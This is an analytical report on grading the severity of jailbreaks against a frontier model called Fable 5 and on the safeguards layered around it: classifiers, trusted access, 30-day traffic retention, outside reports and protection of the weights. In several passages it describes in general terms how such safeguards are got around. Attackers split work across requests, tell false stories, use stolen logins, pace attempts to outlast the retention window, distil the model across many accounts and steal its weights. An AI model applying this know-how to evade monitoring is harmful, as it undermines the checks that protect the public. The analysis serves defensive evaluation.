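| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
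| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at getting language models to cooperate. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker valuable help, but only if the hacker is also very good at prompting. Anthropic lowers the capability score if many of the answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

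The sum of the four scores determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples: CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 for help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain.

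If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is serious enough on its own.

### Log4Shell at different dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the first rule. It sets two hypothetical cases in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell would have given an attacker something new, so its capability gain is above zero. The assessor then scores the other three axes and adds up the scores.

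In a third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Scanners already detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in each case. Unpatched systems would still be at risk, but the jailbreak would no longer add to that risk.

The minimum level therefore can't be permanent. Presumably, it stops an assessor from lowering a jailbreak's grade on a given date, but a later assessment can make a new comparison.

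By the same logic, if weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, its capability gain was zero and it was CJS-0, even though the technique was simple and soon widely known. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the scale supports the position Anthropic had taken. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and CNAS's proposal had independently included the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks. But the rule settles the disagreement only for people who already accept that the report was a fair test of what the technique could do.

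### Who sets the baseline

The capability score depends on which tools are counted as already available. Anthropic counts scanners, public hacking tools and other widely available models, and in the Amazon case it compared Fable with several of its own models. Each stronger model a company releases may therefore lower the scores of later jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks are harder to grade when another model has the skill they unlock but refuses to use it. If GPT-5.5 could write a certain exploit only after being jailbroken too, an assessor might or might not count that exploit as already available. Counting it would let a company excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to another company's, but excluding it could give a high score to a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere with a little effort.

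The choice between a capability score of 0 and 1 matters more than any other on the scale, because a zero cancels everything else. It is also one of the hardest to check, since an assessor has to decide how many other models to test, how many attempts to give each one and whether to tell them where the flaw is. A weak model given that hint may look as capable as a strong one that found the flaw alone.

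### When a sum hides a severe jailbreak

Adding scores can make sense if each point multiplies the expected harm by a fixed amount. If one point on any axis tripled the expected harm, two extra points would mean nine times the harm, and the total would reflect all four factors multiplied together. Stopping at a capability gain of zero fits this logic, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

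The table illustrates what can still go wrong, using invented scores and assuming that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one unknown flaw in software that runs power grids; one team knows the technique | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gives beginners slight help with many kinds of attack; the prompt is public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
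| The same public prompt after free tools catch up | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The narrow jailbreak in the first row has a total score less than half that of the public prompt, although a single use could cause a disaster. High scores on the other axes can make up for a small capability gain, but an attacker with one excellent target may not need breadth.

Anthropic anticipated this problem and lets the assessor raise a jailbreak's level if it produces something like a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The assessor could therefore raise the first jailbreak to critical. But this is left to the assessor's judgement, so the most dangerous narrow jailbreaks could still be graded too low. A stricter scale would set a high minimum level whenever the capability gain was at its maximum.

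Secrecy creates a similar problem. The technique in the first row scores 0 for discoverability because one team is keeping it confidential. If someone leaked it, the score could rise to the maximum that same day. A low level may therefore be a poor reason to delay a fix.

CNAS's proposal, published on June 26, classifies jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth distinguishes a technique that gets one answer from one that works through a long conversation or agent task. UK AISI's work on Fable 5 shows why that is useful, since its testers had a jailbreak for single answers within hours but needed days to extend it to multi-step agent tasks. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, though a jailbreak that fails on long tasks would probably score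 lower on capability gain or ease of weaponisation.

Neither scale accounts for where a company has installed the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws, which has the same weakness. CVSS also does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it.

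### Who does the scoring

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to grade them low. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this problem from the researchers' side. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and set their own timetable for repairs. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

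They support Anthropic's scale but want independent experts to hear appeals. A company could still overrule the experts with its leadership's approval, but it would have to publish how often it did so. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive reports, grade them and inform every affected developer. The CERT Coordination Center has had a similar role for ordinary software since 1988.

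CNAS would assign the grading to CAISI and the National Security Agency. Neither has a commercial stake in a low score, but government assessors aren't always neutral. CAISI answers to the department that imposed the June order, and an administration in a dispute with a company might welcome a high score. Publishing the tests behind each score would help with both commercial and political bias, because outsiders could then repeat the comparison with weaker models.

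Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Participants don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can also tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic still decides how severe each jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that participants in Anthropic's reporting programme for biological and chemical weapons still had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and couldn't see the criteria used to grade their reports.

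### Revision and adoption

While Fable was still offline, Politico reported, according to the Miami Herald, that the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for judging AI security risks and deciding when the government should intervene. Anthropic's draft scale covers only how to judge the risks. It doesn't specify a level at which a government should suspend a model, which was the question in June.

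Resilient Cyber's author would rather the scale join AIVSS, a project at OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards, than stay with the companies whose models it grades. AIVSS covers AI vulnerabilities more broadly. The author is a founding member, along with people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies.

Anthropic appears to have started using the scale's categories. In September, it gave an example of a "critical" jailbreak that would score high on all four axes. By early December, there was no sign of a revised draft or of another developer grading its own models' jailbreaks on the scale.

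## Access checks, monitoring and the limits of filtering requests

Anthropic's case for selling Fable doesn't require the classifiers to catch every attack. When it announced the model's return in June, Anthropic argued that no safeguard is perfect but that its safeguards together make Fable "very difficult to misuse". Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that an attacker has to defeat several imperfect safeguards instead of one.

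The classifiers work at the interface, where customers' requests come in and answers go out. They assess text within seconds, usually one conversation at a time. Another safeguard adds the most protection if it uses information the classifiers don't have, has more time, or covers a route that doesn't pass through the interface.

| Safeguard | What it can catch that a request filter misses | Where it is weak |
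|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A harmful request that the classifier scored as safe | A false story can persuade the model |
| Identity checks and trusted access | A user with no legitimate reason to ask | Logins can be stolen, and approved people can be dishonest |
| Later analysis of stored traffic | A pattern across many requests or accounts | The attacker already has the answers |
| Action against accounts | Further attempts by a known attacker | The attacker may open another account |
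| Jailbreak reports and retraining | A technique the company hadn't thought of | The finder may keep it secret |
| Protection of the weights | An attempt to take the model itself | A state may be able to break in |

A main model trained to refuse risky requests works from the same text as the classifier, but it may understand more of that text. In tests on violent extremism, Anthropic found that when simulated users tried to "start fresh" partway through a conversation, Mythos 5 still took their earlier messages into account.

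A company can act against an attacker's account only after another safeguard has identified the attacker. Identity checks make this much more effective, because an attacker whose account is closed must then pass a check under another name to open a new one, which might otherwise take five minutes.

### Trusted access and how people can abuse it

An identity check can establish who is sending a request, which the request's text can't. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic recommended that security professionals use Opus 4.8 for dual-use work and apply through its Cyber Verification Program. Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Forrester, puts membership at roughly 50 organisations in April and 150 in June.

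OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. Security teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI kept some rules for everyone it approved, including bans on stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorisation. In August, it divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers, described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber for checking exploits and for more advanced research.

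Trusted access may also reduce the number of jailbreaks in circulation. Forrester predicted that almost every security team's first shared document about Fable would be a list of prompts for getting past the fallbacks. Legitimate security workers would then be developing and sharing jailbreaks, which a consultant with approved access has little reason to do.

But an approved account is valuable to a criminal because it works without a jailbreak. Anyone with a Red login can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95% of requests for advanced attack work in OpenAI's tests. A criminal might steal a login, bribe an employee or lie on an application. According to Anthropic, some attempted misuse of AI models had involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers, which was difficult to detect without monitoring the customers' traffic (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention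 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

The risk of a lost login grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing a usable login (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 40% with 50 organisations and 78% with 150. OpenAI also lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its cybersecurity models into products and services for their own customers. That brings the models to more defenders, but it may also give access to people OpenAI hasn't vetted.

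A company can limit the damage from a stolen login by giving each user only the access their work requires. Anthropic planned to keep the cybersecurity safeguards on for approved biologists, so the hacking classifiers would still check requests from a thief using a biologist's login.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

On June 9, along with Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changed for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations the company already kept. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers.

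Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A single variation may look like a clumsy question, so the attack is easier to recognize when 300 of them arrive in an hour. State espionage and data extortion may also be detectable only when a classifier examines many requests together.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

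The rule weakened privacy. Forrester pointed out that it overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A bank that gave Fable a client's confidential records would leave a copy outside its control for a month. According to Willing, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and some banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them.

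Forrester also noted that the 30 days match a period in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, and called safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts. The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, because the framework, as Forrester describes it, covers models and not customers' conversations.

Anthropic softened the rule in September after talking to more than 100 business customers, but it did not drop the requirement for everyone, although the headline of Willing's article suggests it did. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which describes the policy after the November launch of version 5.2, still gives a default retention period of 30 days. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work until they move to a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

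Under that system, a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can also hold the encryption keys and have the review fully automated. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. In August, OpenAI announced its own approach, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs.

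These arrangements protect confidential data better, but they may make some attacks harder to detect. If a thief uses a zero-retention customer's login during the temporary period, the real-time classifiers still check the requests, but there is no analysis of stored traffic, which Anthropic had said it needed to detect such thefts. Once customers hold their own records, a campaign spread over several companies may be difficult to detect, since each company's storage would contain only part of the evidence. How well the new system detects such a campaign depends on what its automated monitoring can compare across customers.

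### Reports from outside and rapid retraining

Anyone can report a suspected cybersecurity jailbreak through Anthropic's HackerOne programme. People outside the company didn't build the classifier or choose its training data, so they can find gaps that Anthropic's staff and automated attackers both miss.

In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Anthropic aims, with its partners, to find major jailbreaks before criminals do.

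That depends on finders choosing to report them. Criminals won't, and the HackerOne programme doesn't pay honest finders. Even friendly researchers may take a finding elsewhere first, as the dispute over Amazon's report showed.

Retraining the classifier after one report can then protect everyone. Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique ready by June 30, 18 days after the government's order. Fable was offline in the meantime, so attackers could not use the technique on it. If the model had stayed online, they might have had up to 18 days to do so, or less if Anthropic could have deployed a cruder fix first.

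### Two safeguards that each miss 10%

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 10% × 10% = 1% if their failures are independent.

Now suppose the second safeguard misses 80% of what gets past the first. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first misses 100, and the second misses 80 of those. If the second still misses 10% of all attacks, it misses only 20 of the other 900. Its miss rate when tested alone is the same as before, but the pair now misses 8% of attacks.

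| Second safeguard | Misses when tested alone | Misses among attacks that beat the first | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Similar to the first | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Weak but independent | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Fails on exactly the same attacks | 10% | 100% | 10% |

A company may therefore gain more from adding a mediocre safeguard that works differently from its first than from adding an excellent one that works the same way. A different safeguard that misses half of all attacks reduces the share that get through both to 5%, compared with 8% for a similar one that misses only a tenth.

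Differences in skill between attackers can make safeguards fail together even if the safeguards have nothing in common. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who gets past each safeguard 80% of the time, while the others do so about 2.2% of the time. Each safeguard then misses about 10% of attacks overall. But an expert gets past both 64% of the time, so together the safeguards miss about 6.4% of attacks, nearly all of them by experts. Multiplying the average miss rates would give only 1%, and that figure is most misleading for the determined attackers the extra safeguards are meant to stop.

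A company needs to know how often each safeguard misses the attacks that got past the others. In Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming of an earlier model, adding the answer classifier cut harmful answers from 2% to 0.5%, so it missed about a quarter of the harmful answers that had got past the model's refusals and the request classifier. That is a useful gain, but their tests don't show how it would change against people who had spent weeks studying the complete system.

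### Which real safeguards are likely to fail together

Trained refusal and the classifiers both rely on the conversation, so both can fail when the conversation doesn't reveal the harm. Trajectory Labs exploited this by splitting up attack work. The two safeguards are less likely to fail together when the attacker uses a false story, because the classifier can flag the task even if the story gets past trained refusal.

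Analysis of stored traffic can catch attacks that the original filter missed if it connects requests that looked unrelated. If it only runs a similar classifier over each conversation again, it will tend to miss the same attacks. Human review isn't fully independent either, because reviewers mostly open conversations that an automated system has flagged. An attack that the system doesn't flag may never reach a reviewer.

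Identity checks use different evidence from request filters, so they ought to fail on different attacks. But a stolen login may also weaken the later analysis, because reviewers expect an approved penetration tester to ask for exploits. Someone using the stolen login would stand out only if they behaved quite differently from its owner.

A mistake in policy can affect every safeguard at once. If Anthropic wrongly decides that some kind of security work is harmless, it will train the model to help with that work and the classifiers to allow it, and reviewers will see nothing wrong. Outside reports are the best protection against this kind of error, but only if Anthropic is willing to change the policy.

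### Making jailbreaks slow and costly

At launch, Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. If a jailbreak costs *C* to develop and lets a gang attack *r* victims a day, gaining an average of *v* from each, the gang breaks even after *C*/(*rv*) days, so it loses money only if the jailbreak is stopped before then.

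Suppose the jailbreak takes 20 days of expert work and costs $40,000, and the gang attacks ten victims a day for an average of $1,000 each. The gang recovers its costs after four days. If Anthropic detects and fixes the jailbreak in two days, the gang loses $20,000. If that takes 30 days, the gang makes $260,000. Doubling the cost of the jailbreak would give Anthropic eight days instead of four to fix it before the gang makes a profit, so stronger classifiers and faster detection can partly make up for each other.

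Storing traffic helps because attackers who spend 20 days developing a jailbreak leave a record of many failed attempts. But a patient attacker could work so slowly that Anthropic deletes the earliest attempts before a later one succeeds, unless its systems have already flagged them.

The aim fits ordinary crime better than rare disasters. A ransomware gang needs to use its jailbreak many times, so stopping it after 20 victims prevents most of the harm. A group that needs one dangerous answer about a pathogen only has to succeed once. Later analysis might help investigators find the group, but it would still have the answer, so the safeguards have to prevent that first success.

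The most direct evidence would come from a controlled exercise in which Anthropic gave red-teamers a working jailbreak to use on the live system, without warning the staff who monitor traffic. This would show how long Anthropic took to detect and fix the jailbreak, and how many harmful tasks the red-teamers had completed by then. Anthropic could also publish how many serious jailbreaks it had found through its own monitoring and how many it had learned about from outsiders.

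Some of the evidence is public. UK AISI's tests indicate roughly how long it takes to develop a jailbreak of Fable, and the Amazon case puts a limit on how long one repair took. The experiment with stateful monitoring caught 85% of simulated attack campaigns, which suggests that analysis across accounts can work. Anthropic's report of stolen credentials shows that the company has detected some misuse, but not how much it missed.

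Detection time on Fable itself links these pieces. The launch announcement, the cybersecurity red-teaming results in the system card and the June post on Fable's return give no figure for it. Anthropic said in June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, but this doesn't show how long detection takes, because Anthropic would have said the same if a jailbreak had gone undetected.

Outside evaluators may soon be better able to measure this. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

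### Routes around the interface

Stealing a model's weights defeats almost every other safeguard. The thief can run the model without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it kept ASL-3, its existing standard for protecting weights, although it thought a determined, highly sophisticated and well-resourced state had "a significant chance" of getting the model's unprotected biological abilities. It did not think the risk was higher than for other models on general sale. That is only slightly reassuring, because states that could steal any company's weights would have most reason to steal the best ones.

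Better filters do little to stop a state that might be able to steal the model's weights. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing them and an independent 10% chance of getting the same abilities through a jailbreak, its chance of succeeding by at least one route is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. Reducing the jailbreak risk to 1% lowers the total only to 20.8%, while halving the theft risk to 10% lowers it to 19%.

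Open-weight models offer a legal way to avoid the interface. In February, OpenAI expected many companies to offer models with strong cybersecurity abilities, some of them open-weight, and cited this as a reason to give defenders its own models first. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had confirmed that expectation for attacks on small company networks.

Distillation is harder to classify because a competitor can copy useful abilities from ordinary answers. A million training examples spread over 5,000 accounts is 200 per account, or fewer than seven a day over a month. Each request might be a normal programming question from a seemingly normal customer. A request filter can stop attempts that look like distillation, such as asking for the model's reasoning, but to stop the rest it would have to block ordinary work. Analysis across accounts is more likely to detect distillation, since the accounts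 may share payment details or ask questions in a similar pattern.

Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and it feared that developers would release the copies without proper safeguards. A copy trained on Fable's answers wouldn't learn directly from answers to restricted hacking requests, because Opus 4.8 handles those requests. But it could still become much better at programming, and models that improve at programming have tended to improve at hacking later.

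### Do filters only delay misuse?

Critics can fairly object that someone will eventually find a jailbreak or release an equally capable open-weight model. If misuse is inevitable, honest users put up with false alarms and less privacy without getting lasting protection.

The main reply is that defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. OpenAI followed this reasoning in its programme, which included $10 million in credits for defensive work.

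The value of the delay depends on how quickly people install repairs. If defenders fix 15% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, they fix about 56% of the original total in five months. At 3% a month, they fix only 14%. Forrester expected security teams to suffer from "triage fatigue" as AI tools reported more flaws than the teams could handle, and said open-source maintainers needed more help. Filters are therefore worth more if companies pay for repairs as well as for finding flaws.

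The reply is weaker in biology, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen. A delay might allow time to develop vaccines or better detection, but these usually take longer to develop than a software fix.

### Can layering justify releasing too much?

Defence in depth can make almost any release look acceptable. A company can excuse a weakness in one safeguard by pointing to the others, and nobody may test the whole set together. If a new model would be three times as dangerous as its predecessor without safeguards, and the safeguards halve that risk, the risk still rises by half compared with the predecessor.

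Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 gives this objection some support. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It then relied on new classifiers, trusted access and weight security to release the public version. With these safeguards, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

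Anthropic answers that broad filters let people benefit from Fable's other abilities sooner. At launch, it said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were overly broad. The filters have very little effect on someone who uses Fable for accounting or ordinary programming. This is a good argument for filtering requests rather than withholding the model, if the filters are strong enough. But it doesn't establish how strong they have to be, and Anthropic, which earns money from the release, makes that judgement.

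Other critics doubt the standard itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but calls the best standard Anthropic offers "still woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Both worry mainly about more powerful systems that people may fail to control, a concern that better misuse classifiers would do little to address.

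### Releases that companies have delayed

Both companies have held models back, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that layering always leads to release. In August, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after it reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to approved defenders the same month, had reached only the lower "High" level. The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

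In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In Part 2, published on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted by Johnson).

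The pause suggests that Anthropic didn't think its other safeguards, such as trained refusals, account checks and monitoring, could make up for inadequate classifiers. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't define the standard or say when it will be met, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a later release had met it. The pause is also voluntary and applies to general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted partners first.

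Johnson's article conflates this pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which Anthropic postponed from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees who had been working on advancing its models.

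Delaying the release of a finished model keeps the public from jailbreaking it, but a state could still try to steal its weights. Delaying pretraining gives Anthropic time to improve its security before there are new weights to steal.
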